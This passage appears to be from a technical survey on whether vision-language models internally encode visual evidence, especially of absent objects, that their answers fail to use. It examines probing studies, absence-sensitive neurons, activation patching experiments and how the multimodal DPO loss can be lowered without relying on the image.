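The probe learned to distinguish edited photographs from originals, so it may have relied on traces of editing other than the missing part. The generative editor redraws the whole picture at its own resolution, so an original 450 pixels square may become a copy 1,024 pixels square. The researchers aligned each copy with its original before recording the hidden states, but this doesn't remove every trace. People could see some of them. On a scale from 1 to 5 for signs of editing, annotators gave edited photographs an average of 2.8 and originals 1.4.

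Two results suggest that the probe also relies on such traces. It reaches 0.87 at layer 1, which is early for a model to have identified the part in question and detected that it is missing. The researchers also trained probes on visual tokens from either the region where the part had been or a distant control region. A probe that detected the missing part should do better on the first region, but the AUROC was 0.727 there and 0.734 on the control region.

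The hidden states presumably contain some evidence of absence, because the model computes its answers from them and those answers are better than chance. It is unclear whether they contain more evidence than the model uses in its answers. The probe's higher score would show that they do only if the traces of editing did not contribute to it.

### Neurons that respond to absent words

Unedited photographs avoid this problem. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* introduces VA-QA ("visual absence question answering"), a set of 2,400 yes-or-no questions about 600 pairs of photographs. The photographs in a pair differ in one element, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. Each photograph comes with two questions, one that fits it and one that fits the other photograph. A probe can't answer from the photograph alone or the question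 alone, because every photograph and every question appears with both answers.

LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 95.2% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 48.0% of those whose answer was "no". When the question did not suggest an answer, as in "What is the dog lying on?", the model was right 88.6% of the time. It could usually find the relevant information in a picture, but it often agreed with questions that contradicted the picture.

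The researchers then examined LLaVA's feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. A neuron in such a network produces one number per token. For each neuron, they collected the numbers for words that fit the picture ("bed") and words that didn't ("meadow"), sorted them into bins, and calculated how little the two distributions overlap:

S = 1 − Σₖ √(Pₖ · Aₖ)

Pₖ is the share of present words for which the neuron's value falls in bin k, and Aₖ is the same share for absent words. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With two bins, a neuron that is high for 80% of absent words and 20% of present words would score 1 − (√0.16 + √0.16), or 0.2. Some neurons, mostly in the middle layers, scored above 0.4. The researchers called the high-scoring neurons "visual absence-aware."

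They selected these neurons using only questions that the model had answered correctly. In those questions, the model always answered "no" for absent words and "yes" for present ones, so a neuron that anticipated the answer would score as well as one that detected absence. But the neurons also stayed active for absent words when the model went on to answer "yes", and the probability of "no" remained low. This is the best evidence in the study that LLaVA registers a mismatch and then gives an answer that doesn't reflect it.

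The neurons have only a small effect on the answers. The researchers set to zero the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of nine middle layers, about 0.26% of all neurons. Accuracy on "no" questions fell from 48.0% to 41.5%, while accuracy on "yes" questions rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Doubling the selected neurons' values raised accuracy on "no" questions only to 50.5%. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the information may have little influence on the model's answers.

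The researchers trained a separate classifier, a small neural network, to detect absent words from the neurons' values. They replaced LLaVA's answer with "no" whenever the classifier found an absent word and with "yes" otherwise. Accuracy rose to 77.5% on questions whose correct answer was "no" and fell to 89.5% on those whose correct answer was "yes". This raises d′ from 1.6 to 2.0, so the improvement reflects more than a greater readiness to answer "no". However, the signal seems to be weaker on the questions LLaVA gets wrong. In validation, on questions LLaVA had answered correctly, the classifier caught 94% of the absent words. If it did equally well on such questions in the main test, it caught only about 62% of the absent words that LLaVA had missed.

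It is also unclear whether the neurons register absence itself. The researchers asked about the purpose of objects, for example whether an empty hanger is used for hanging clothes. The right answer is "yes", although the picture contains no clothes. With LLaVA-1.5, their system answered about 90% of these questions correctly, so the classifier usually didn't mark words like "clothes" as absent. The researchers count this as a strength, and it does help the system answer questions, but it suggests that the neurons track whether the question fits the picture rather than whether the thing it names is missing.

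When the prompt is just "Describe this image", the classifier can't detect an absence before the model answers, because it needs a word to check and "bench" appears only once the model has written it. The researchers' system then goes back and replaces the word. The researchers also found that the neurons' response weakens as the text gets longer.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) explain how a neuron in a network can respond to the absence of a concept. They studied image classifiers, not vision-language models. By their definition, a neuron encodes a concept's absence if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires an inhibiting connection from whatever detects the concept and a separate input that otherwise keeps the neuron active. For example, a classifier can treat the absence of another breed's snout as evidence that a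 dog is an Irish setter.

Similarly, the word "meadow" could activate a neuron in LLaVA while a meadow in the picture inhibits it. The neuron would then be most active when the question mentions a meadow and the picture lacks one. Under the definition Hesse and colleagues use, a test of this would have to add a meadow to the picture and change nothing else, so comparing two different photographs of dogs would not be enough.

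### Predicting errors before the first word

Kogilathota and colleagues also read hidden states before the model wrote anything, but they trained their classifiers to predict whether the answer would be wrong. They gave eight open models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4 judge which answers contained hallucinations. The classifiers were small neural networks with three hidden layers. For seven of the eight models, classifiers reading the state at the last token of the question reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. Those reading the image encoder's output reached 0.61 to 0.79.

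A classifier can score well on this task by recognizing hard questions. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half. A classifier that can only tell which half a question belongs to would reach an AUROC of about 0.75. Real error rates varied more, from 6% for the easiest subject area to 47% for questions about time and video.

The results from the image encoder fit this explanation. A classifier that receives only the encoder's output has no access to the question, so it can't detect whether the thing asked about is missing. Yet on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it reached 0.79, perhaps by learning which kinds of picture come with hard questions. Some of the test pictures may also have appeared in its training data, because the researchers split the data at random and 3,926 of the questions come from AMBER, which has only 1,004 pictures.

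Differences between types of question can't fully explain the classifier's accuracy. On questions about objects alone, the average AUROC was still 0.88, compared with 0.71 for relations between objects. If a model tends to answer "yes", most of its errors about objects concern absent ones, so the classifier may predict these errors partly by detecting absence. It may also be responding to weak evidence of any kind, such as a small object in a dark corner. Testing it only on questions the model answered correctly could separate these explanations. If the classifier detects absence, it should give higher scores when the object is absent than when it is present.

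### Do models invent a picture to answer from?

Asadi and colleagues found that models often answer as if they had seen a picture when none was sent. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) called such answers "mirages" and asked whether models also give them when there is a picture.

The researchers used a substitute label because a mirage can't be identified from the answer alone. They had each model answer every question with and without the picture. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the response to the picture "mirage-like". If the model without the picture said it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty, they labeled the response to the picture "non-mirage-like". They left out the remaining cases.

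Neither label indicates whether the model used the picture. A model might use an X-ray to correctly report no pneumonia and still count as mirage-like because it would have guessed the same without the X-ray. The non-mirage label depends only on how the model responds when the picture is missing.

To stop the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question and chose pairs of phrasings about the same picture that led to different labels. Linear probes trained on these pairs were 57 to 75% accurate on individual benchmarks in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier given only the words of the responses was 45 to 67% accurate. The probes' advantage was sometimes tiny, as on one set of medical questions, where Ovis's probe was 68% accurate and the word-based classifier 67%.

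Another type of probe, which used the difference between a model's hidden states with and without the picture, was 97% accurate for Ovis on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. The ordinary linear probe reached 75%. But the researchers had also defined the labels by comparing the responses with and without the picture, and the hidden states come from a pass over those finished responses. If one response is a diagnosis and the other says there is no image, the states will differ whether or not the model used the picture, so the probe can recover part of the definition of the label. Because the hidden states are computed from finished responses, none of the results in *Mirage Probes* show what a model registers before it answers.

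Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. With "textual biases", the model can get the answer from the question alone. With "spurious images", the model constructs false visual content internally and answers from that. Their evidence for the second cause is indirect. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions on average made the correct answer about a third less probable for Ovis than the bare prompt "What is the answer?" did. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, the questions made the correct answer about three times as probable as the bare prompt did.

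The researchers reason that a model that gets no help from the text must be drawing on an imagined picture. But the model could also be following a habit, such as answering "yes" whenever someone asks about a disease. They present the two causes as a hypothesis and leave the causal tests to later work. They found no mirage signal in the vision encoder or the projection, so if imagined pictures exist, they probably arise inside the language model.

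### Does the encoder see what LLaVA gets wrong?

Two other studies seem to disagree about where LLaVA's errors begin. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute them to the language model. They tested whether LLaVA-1.5's image encoder could answer the questions that the full model had answered wrongly in the random version of POPE. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For each question, they measured how similar CLIP's representation of the picture was to its representation of "A photo of a [object]". CLIP answered 83% of the questions correctly.

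This looks like strong evidence that the encoder detects what LLaVA gets wrong, but the other figures they report tell a different story. CLIP's recall, the share of present objects it detected, was 98.3%, and its precision, the share of its detections that were right, was 83.7%. If π is the share of these questions about present objects and s is the share of absent objects that CLIP correctly rejected, then

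0.830 = 0.983π + s(1 − π)

0.837 = 0.983π / (0.983π + (1 − s)(1 − π))

The solution is π ≈ 0.82 and s ≈ 0.15. So in about 82% of its errors, LLaVA denied an object that was present, and always answering "present" would have scored about 82%. When LLaVA reported an object that wasn't there, CLIP made the same mistake about 85% of the time.

The test gives little reason to think that the encoder registers absences that LLaVA misses, though the encoder's output may still contain evidence of these absences. A stricter similarity threshold might have rejected more of the absent objects. CLIP also matches a whole picture with a caption, while LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch.

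Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's word probabilities with those it gives without a picture, and found that the two were closer when LLaVA answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This supports their view that the language prior contributes to errors, though most of these errors were again denials of objects that were present.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, suggest that a model can begin to hallucinate an object while it processes the picture. They asked LLaVA to describe a photograph of a skateboarder that contains no bench, and it reported two. A linear probe gave "bench" a high probability at several image tokens. LLaVA processes the picture before the question, and each token's state depends only on the tokens before it, so neither the question nor LLaVA's own description can have caused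 those high probabilities.

However, the probe learned from the objects that LLaVA mentions, not from those in the photographs. A high value means that the picture resembles those for which LLaVA writes "bench", and LLaVA did write it here. The value could be high because something in the picture looks like a bench, or because LLaVA tends to add benches to scenes of this kind. Tan and colleagues show the probe's output for only one conversation.

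The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. CLIP accepted most of the absent objects that LLaVA reported, as we would expect if some of these errors begin in the encoder. The neurons in LLaVA-1.5 seem to indicate that in other errors, the model registers a mismatch between the question and the picture but still answers "yes".

In small open models, researchers have found signals that correlate with absence, but they haven't yet shown that a hidden state registers a particular missing thing. *MissingBench-Verified* already contains the photographs for a better test. Ninety-eight of its 175 source photographs have several edited copies, each with a different part missing. Suppose one copy of a bicycle photograph lacks the handlebar and another lacks the front wheel, and a researcher asks the model whether a handlebar is visible in each. Both copies have traces of editing,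 so a probe can't separate them just by detecting those traces. If the probe separates them when the model answers "clearly visible" both times, that would be good evidence that the hidden state registers the missing handlebar but the answer doesn't report it.

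## Whether encoded visual evidence shapes the answer

Even if a probe found the missing handlebar in a model's hidden state, the model might not use that part of the state when it answers. To find out, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes too, as Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use specifies.

### What activation patching can establish

The usual method is activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researchers then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and one token with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now writes "Paris", the copied state was enough to change the answer. If it still writes "Rome",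 the information that separates the two cities was somewhere else. With a vision-language model, the two runs can use the same question with different pictures.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise care in interpreting the results of the technique, which is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, among other names. An unchanged answer is especially ambiguous, because the copied state may contain nothing relevant or other tokens may carry the same information. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines the possibility that two parts of a model have an effect only in combination, which researchers can miss if they patch one part at a time. A changed answer shows what the copied state can do in its new surroundings, but not what the original state was doing there.

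### Colours, materials and shapes

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how many of a model's errors occur even though its hidden states contain the evidence for the right answer. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL questions about objects in everyday photographs, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", and listed the possible answers. Their probe uses only the visual tokens that cover the object. At each layer, it applies the logit lens to these tokens and measures how highly the correct word ranks among the options. If the light is red and "red" outranks nine of the ten other colours at a token, that token scores 0.9. The probe averages the scores across the object's tokens, and a small classifier combines the averages from all layers into a verdict.

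A separate probe checks whether the model has located the object. It measures how strongly the object's name in the question draws on the right part of the picture through attention, the step in each layer at which one token's state draws on the states of earlier tokens. The researchers count the evidence as encoded only if both probes succeed. By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the evidence for 84.4% of its errors and Qwen for 70.0%.

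Both probes can be wrong, so the researchers also derive a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors for which the hidden states contain the evidence, q the share on which the combined probe finds nothing, and r the chance that it finds nothing when the evidence really is missing. Errors with missing evidence make up 1 − μ of the total, and the probe finds nothing on a fraction r of them. It may also find nothing on some of the others, so

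q ≥ r(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − q/r

For LLaVA, q is 15.6%. Nobody can observe r because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. In its place, the researchers used the rate at which the probe found nothing after they added noise to the object, enough to weaken the evidence but not enough to hide the answer from a person. The published lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's bound implies that this rate was about 69% (1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.77). The matching upper bound is less informative. The researchers blurred everything around the object to make it stand out, but this raised the probe's detection rate for LLaVA only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

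The lower bound holds only if the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is missing as when the object is noisy. The researchers assume this, but there is some reason to doubt it. If the encoder loses the colour of a fire engine but still registers a fire engine, the visual tokens may favour "red" because fire engines usually are red, and the probe will then detect evidence that isn't there. Noise hides the fire engine as well as its colour, which removes this cue and makes the estimate of r too high. LLaVA's lower bound would be 69% if the true r were 0.5, and 48% if it were 0.3.

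Some of the errors may also be disagreements about words. The researchers merged labels in the photo collection to reduce the number of options, so beige counts as white and octagonal counts as triangular. A model choosing between round, square, curved, triangular and curly for an octagonal sign could reasonably say "round", and would be marked wrong. The probe learns from the merged labels, so it can pick up this convention, but the model can't. It is unclear how many errors are of this kind, but each one makes it look as if the model failed to use visual information it had encoded.

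In their one test of whether the model uses this evidence, the researchers multiplied the relative weight of attention from the text to the object by about seven. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not, but it also made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The probe's result therefore predicts which errors are easier to correct, although about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained.

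The object was in the picture in every question, so the study covers errors such as calling a red light green but provides no direct evidence about models reporting a light that isn't there.

### The blue banana and the full patch

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* also concerns visible colour, but studies what happens when the colour contradicts a strong expectation. The researchers tested ten models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 493 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary banana and the same banana coloured blue. They examined whether a model that called the blue banana "yellow" had encoded less of the difference in its hidden states.

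The researchers measured the distance between the hidden states for the two pictures. On average, the distance was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large when a model answered "blue" as when it answered "yellow", depending on the model. Linear probes also did about equally well for both answers. This counts against the idea that the models simply overlook the change. However, the researchers acknowledge that probes trained on particular colours would better test whether the states encode the colour itself. A hidden state could reflect that a recoloured banana looks odd without encoding "blue".

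The researchers also report that, across seven models, how far "blue" leads "yellow" in the last layer predicts how often a model succeeds (rank correlation 0.85), while the distance between the states does not (0.20). The first correlation is nearly guaranteed by definition, since they counted a success whenever "blue" finished with the higher score.

They then used activation patching on nine of the models, with 100 pictures for each. They ran a model on the ordinary banana, copied the model's hidden states at one middle layer, and inserted them while it processed the blue banana.

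| States replaced | Answers that changed from the colour shown to the expected one |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 60–84% |
| Visual tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The result for all tokens is only weak evidence that this layer decides the answer. Each layer computes its states from the layer below, so once the researchers have replaced every state at one layer with those from the ordinary banana, the layers above repeat what they did for the ordinary banana. The patch comes close to swapping the picture halfway through, which is why the model now answers "yellow". The same patch at almost any other layer should have a similar effect, so the result confirms that the answer depends on the picture but not that this layer decides it.

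The patching experiment also doesn't show that evidence already inside the model could have corrected an error, because the patch mostly turns correct answers into wrong ones. If a model already called the blue banana "yellow", states from a yellow banana can't make it say "blue", and none of 900 attempts produced that kind of change.

The partial patches are more informative because they show that, at this depth, the visual tokens still carry nearly all of the information that determines the colour in the answer. Replacing the last token's state makes almost no difference, whatever that state contains, because later layers can read the colour from the visual tokens again. This should make us cautious about any study that examines or replaces only the last token in a model's middle layers.

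The researchers tried to correct errors by steering, which meant adding the average difference between states for altered and ordinary pictures to every token. On 293 new pictures, this raised the share of correct colours by at most 3.4 percentage points, from 83.6 to 87.0% in InternVL2. This is a small gain if the models really do encode the colour almost every time, but adding the same direction for every picture is a crude way to help a model use the information it encodes.

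### "Yes", "no" and a patch that changes nothing

The patches in *Encoded but Disconnected* had almost no effect, which seems to contradict the banana study. The paper examines 200 errors from each of three models on the hardest version of POPE. The questions are about whether an object is present, so the results bear directly on absence.

The study applies the logit lens at the last token of the question and counts the true answer as encoded if it is the most probable word in at least one of a range of middle layers. By this measure, the true answer was encoded in 74.5% of the errors in LLaVA-1.5, 91.0% in Qwen2.5-VL and 68.5% in InternVL3. It was encoded in 95 to 100% of cases where a model wrongly answered "no", but in fewer than 5% of cases where a model wrongly answered "yes".

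At face value, this means that models often encode an object's presence when they wrongly answer "no", but almost never encode its absence when they wrongly answer "yes". A simpler reading is that the middle layers favour "yes" whatever the picture shows, which would produce the same pattern because "yes" is the correct answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second.

LLaVA's results fit the simpler explanation almost exactly. Of its 200 errors, 148 were wrong "no" answers. Middle layers that always favoured "yes" would match the truth for 74% of the errors, and the study found that they matched it for 74.5%. When the researchers added the reading from layer 12 to the final scores, 85.9% of the wrong "no" answers became "yes", and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers changed. Adding a constant bonus for "yes" would produce the same pattern. The study reports no accuracy gain from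 applying one such correction to the whole benchmark, as we would expect if it only moves the criterion.

If the middle layers also favour "yes" before the model correctly answers "no", their lean towards "yes" has nothing to do with the picture. The appendices don't show whether this happens, because they pool all correct answers. They report that in LLaVA the correct answer is among the five most probable words at layer 19 in 98.5% of correct cases, but "yes" and "no" could both be among the five.

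The other two models are harder to interpret because the study's figures for them conflict. The study classifies errors by whether the wrong answer is the one the model generally tends to give. One can work out from the sizes of these classes, and from the overall rates, how often the middle layers favoured "no" before the model wrongly answered "yes".

| Model | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Of these, "no" in the middle layers (from class sizes) | The same (from overall rates) |
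|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 148 | 52 | Not given | 1 (2%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 158 | 42 | 18 (43%) | At least 24 (57%) |
| InternVL3 | 84 | 116 | 16 (14%) | At least 53 (46%) |

Only LLaVA's figure agrees with the claim of fewer than 5%. Some of the differences may come from which layers the researchers scanned, which they note affects the class sizes. The labels for the models' leanings are also puzzling. The study describes LLaVA as leaning towards "yes", though three quarters of its errors are "no" answers, and InternVL3 as leaning towards "no", though most of its errors are "yes" answers.

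If the higher figures are right, "no" appears in the middle layers before many of the wrong "yes" answers in Qwen and InternVL3. This would still be weak evidence that the models had detected that something was absent. A match in any one layer counts, and the scan covers 12 layers in Qwen and 21 in InternVL3, so a reading that switches between the two words will often match the correct answer by chance. To rule this out, we would need to know how often "no" appears before a correct "yes".

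The patching result has a more basic problem. Suppose a picture contains a bench, but the model says "no" when asked whether there is one. The researchers take a hidden state from a donor run, in which the model answered a different question correctly, and insert it into the first run. They require the two questions to have opposite correct answers, so that the donor can't simply impose the right answer. The donor run must therefore use a picture without the object in question, about which the model correctly said "no". The researchers then check whether the inserted state changes the first answer to "yes". Since both runs ended in "no", there is little reason to expect that change, whether or not the first run had encoded the bench.

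Unsurprisingly, then, no answer changed in 50 pairs for LLaVA or 44 for Qwen, and at most one in 50 changed at any one place in InternVL3. The single exception was an attention head, one of the parallel units that carry out attention, at layer 20 of InternVL3. Patching it corrected 26% of the errors in one sample and 32% in another, but replacing its output with zeros also corrected 10%, and replacing it with random numbers of the same size corrected 14%. The head draws almost entirely on its own position, and its output favours neither "yes" nor "no", so any disturbance to it may simply be enough to change the answer when the two are nearly tied.

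A different intervention has large effects at the same depth of the same model. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten models which quarter of a picture an object was in. They calculated the average hidden state for each quarter and pushed the state from the true quarter towards another one. At the final token of layer 20 in InternVL3-8B, this moved the answer to the chosen quarter 45.5 percentage points more often than a random push of the same size. This shows that changes at this token can change the answer when they point towards a different one. It doesn't show that ordinary states have this much influence, because the push was five times the natural difference between quarters.

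Wang and Xu also found that the effect depends on where and when they intervene. Pushes at the object's name in the question had almost no effect in the first eight layers of any model, even though the object's position was already readable there. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, pushes at the object's name no longer had an appreciable immediate effect in eight of the ten models. The pushes had an effect in all ten when the prompt asked the model to describe where it saw the object. So when a patch fails at one layer, token or prompt, the information may still reach the answer by another route.

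The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the banana study, patching all visual tokens at once changed the answer, while patching only the last token did not. *Encoded but Disconnected* patched one token at a time and used donors that would not be expected to change the answer.

### Reading, looking and extrapolating

The most convincing evidence that models fail to use what they have encoded about visible things comes from a test without patching. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) showed models images of text passages and asked questions about them. With letters 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the words containing the answer for 84% of the questions. It answered 66.4% of those questions correctly from its own transcript, but only 55.7% from the image.

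The model wrote the words down itself, so the objection that a probe, rather than the model, identified them is much weaker here. It did so in a separate run, and might have extracted less from the image when it had a question to answer. But Shi also applied the logit lens to the visual tokens during wrong answers, and found the words as readable as during right ones.

The gap is smaller in stronger models. It was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and zero for Gemini 4. Shi attributes this to reasoning, during which models often quote the relevant passage before answering. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to answer with its reasoning left blank, its gap rose from 6.0 to 13.1 points. Results from small models that answer without reasoning first may therefore overstate how much evidence the newest models leave unused.

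Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Seeing but Not Believing* by measuring attention. They used questions for which people had marked the part of the picture that contains the answer. In the deeper layers, models attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the picture, even when they answered wrongly. The researchers then used this attention to highlight the region in the picture and asked the questions again, which improved accuracy in four model families.

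This shows that the models attended to a useful part of the image, which is a weaker claim than the title implies. A model can draw heavily on the tokens for a price tag and still misread the price. The improvement also doesn't show that the model had encoded the answer in the first run, because the second run used a new picture with fewer distractions.

The last case involves a bias that models share with people. In the Watanabe illusion, a short sloping line sits inside a circle on the left, and eleven dots run down the right edge. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people which dot it would hit, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth from the top. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant, also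 chose dots that were too low, naming the top dot in only 2 of 299 trials.

Linear probes on the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-32B could locate the target dot to within about 0.7 of a dot on average, but the model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. Telling the model about the illusion or asking it to ignore prior knowledge did not help, so it is unlikely that the model had computed the right answer but not reported it.

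This model clearly encodes accurate information about the line even though its report is inaccurate. It is less certain whether the model ever computes which dot the line would hit. The probe's training examples pair lines with the dots they would hit, so the probe may have learned to extend the line, a step the model has to perform for itself. Watanabe and colleagues do find that the logit lens favours "1", the correct dot, in layers 35 to 45 of 64, before "5" replaces it. But "1" is also a natural first guess for any number, and it rises in the same layers when the prompt asks for the topmost dot, for which "1" is correct regardless of the line. As the researchers suggest, a better test would have the line point to a dot in the middle of the column.

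### Why absence is the harder case

All of the evidence in the previous subsection concerns things that are in the picture. A printed word, a colour or a line occupies particular visual tokens, where researchers can look for it, but an absent bench has no tokens of its own. In the models that most of these studies examine, the visual tokens also come before the question, so they can't encode that the thing the user asks about is missing. They can encode grass, a path and a litter bin. To answer that there is no bench, the model has to compare the question with all of these and estimate whether a bench would have been visible.

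The appendix to *Encoded but Unused* suggests extending its probe to questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" by searching all the visual tokens for the word "bicycle". A high score would be evidence of a bicycle, but a low score could mean either that there is no bicycle or that the encoder missed one. Highlighting the relevant region is also difficult when an object is absent, because nobody can say which part of the picture to highlight for a missing bench.

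Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used patching to study absent objects. They took POPE questions about objects that were not in the picture, to which their five models wrongly answered "yes" 13 to 16% of the time. They added noise to the visual tokens until the answers were no better than chance. Then they restored one component of the model at a time to its state from the run without noise, and measured how far this moved the answer towards "no".

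On questions the model got right, one group of components usually favoured the correct answer, "no", with 61 to 83% of their effects in that direction. On questions it got wrong, only 21 to 33% of their effects favoured "no", and on average they favoured "yes". The visual information these components carry seems to support the false answer in those cases. If the model had clear evidence of absence and other parts of the network overrode it, we might expect the components to keep favouring "no" even when the model answered wrongly.

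The experiment's design guarantees part of this result. The model says "yes" with the clean picture, so restoring the clean states has to move the answer towards "yes" overall. The researchers also selected these components because they did more for the true answer when the model was right than when it was wrong. This criterion excluded any component that favoured "no" equally in both cases, as unused evidence of absence would.

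Another result gives a clearer reason to treat errors about colour separately from errors about whether an object is present. Liu, Zhong and colleagues weakened a second group of components, which were more active during hallucinations. This cut invented objects by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. It also reduced errors about relations between objects, but not errors about attributes. If colour and presence errors have partly different causes, we can't assume that a high rate of unused evidence for colours also applies to objects such as benches.

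Other findings about absence are also weaker than those about visible things. On *MissingBench-Verified*, hidden states separated edited photographs from originals better than the answers did, but traces of editing may explain the difference. In the test by Ren, Yu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's image encoder appears to have accepted most of the objects the model had invented. The best evidence that a model can register an absence without using it comes from neurons in LLaVA-1.5 that respond to words for things missing from the image. Switching these neurons off changed only a few answers.

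When a model misstates the colour of a bench or misreads a sign, its hidden states may well contain the correct information. They may also contain it when the model describes a bench that isn't there, but it is equally possible that the encoder produced features resembling a bench, or that nothing in the model checked the answer against the image.

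## What the preference objective rewards

Training on preferred and rejected answers adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Any change that reduces the loss counts as an improvement, even if it doesn't make the model rely more on the picture. The loss formula and the preference labels determine which changes reduce the loss.

### The DPO loss for a picture and two answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss for text-only models, and later researchers added the picture to the input. For a picture m, a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it is

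loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

r⁺ = β · log[π(y⁺ | m, x) / π₀(y⁺ | m, x)]

r⁻ = β · log[π(y⁻ | m, x) / π₀(y⁻ | m, x)]

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The ratio π/π₀ is the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the reward gap r⁺ − r⁻ into the probability that a rater would prefer y⁺.

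The frozen copy and the constant β come from reinforcement learning, where the model earns a reward for good answers and pays a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from its starting point. The best model under that scheme multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z(m, x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r = β · log(π/π₀) + β · log Z(m, x)

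Z is a sum over every possible answer, which has too many terms to compute. But Z is the same for two answers to the same question about the same picture, so it cancels in r⁺ − r⁻.

### Lowering the loss without looking

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both rewards are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose the preferred answer describes a woman and her phone, and the rejected answer adds a bench that isn't there. Training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 20 and doesn't change that of the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, the gap between the rewards is 0.1 × 20 = 2, σ(2) is 0.881, and the loss falls to 0.127. If the rejected answer has 100 tokens, a drop of 20 makes each token about 18% less probable on average.

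The loss is the same whether the model has learned to check the grass behind the woman for a bench or has lowered the probability of answers that mention benches by the same factor, whatever the picture shows.

A comparison between two pictures would distinguish these cases. Take the same answer under the original picture m and a second picture m′:

−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | m, x) / π₀(y⁺ | m, x)] − β · log[π(y⁺ | m′, x) / π₀(y⁺ | m′, x)])

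If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor under both pictures, the difference is zero and this term stays at 0.693. A real training run can get stuck near this value. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a model that both describes and generates images ended with a loss of 0.691 when trained on preferred and rejected images, because the gap between the two had hardly moved from its starting point. It ended at 0.219 when trained on preferred and rejected texts.

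A shortcut that works early also weakens the training signal for learning anything else. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(r⁻ − r⁺). That factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once r⁺ exceeds r⁻ by 2, which leaves less than a quarter of the original signal for learning to use the picture. *DA-DPO* (2026) reports that multimodal DPO tends to over-optimize the easier pairs. Pairs that a model can settle from the wording alone are probably among them.

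### Training with the pictures removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined how much DPO learns from the pictures in its training data. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the pictures and once without them. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about pictures, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without pictures did about as well, or slightly better.

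This suggests that DPO learned little from the pictures. But ordinary DPO raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little gain to lose by removing them.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The image term is the two-picture comparison above, with the second picture made by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original. The anchor term is −log σ(r⁺), which falls only if the preferred answer becomes more probable than it was before training. They added it because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the answers, and training often widens that gap while making both answers less probable.

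The table works out the three terms for some possible changes, with β = 0.1.

| Change in log-probability | DPO term | Image term | Anchor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.08 |
| Rejected answer −20 under any picture | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.51 |
| Preferred answer −10, rejected answer −30, under any picture | 0.127 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 2.13 |
| Rejected answer −20 under any picture, preferred answer −20 under the cropped picture only | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.95 |

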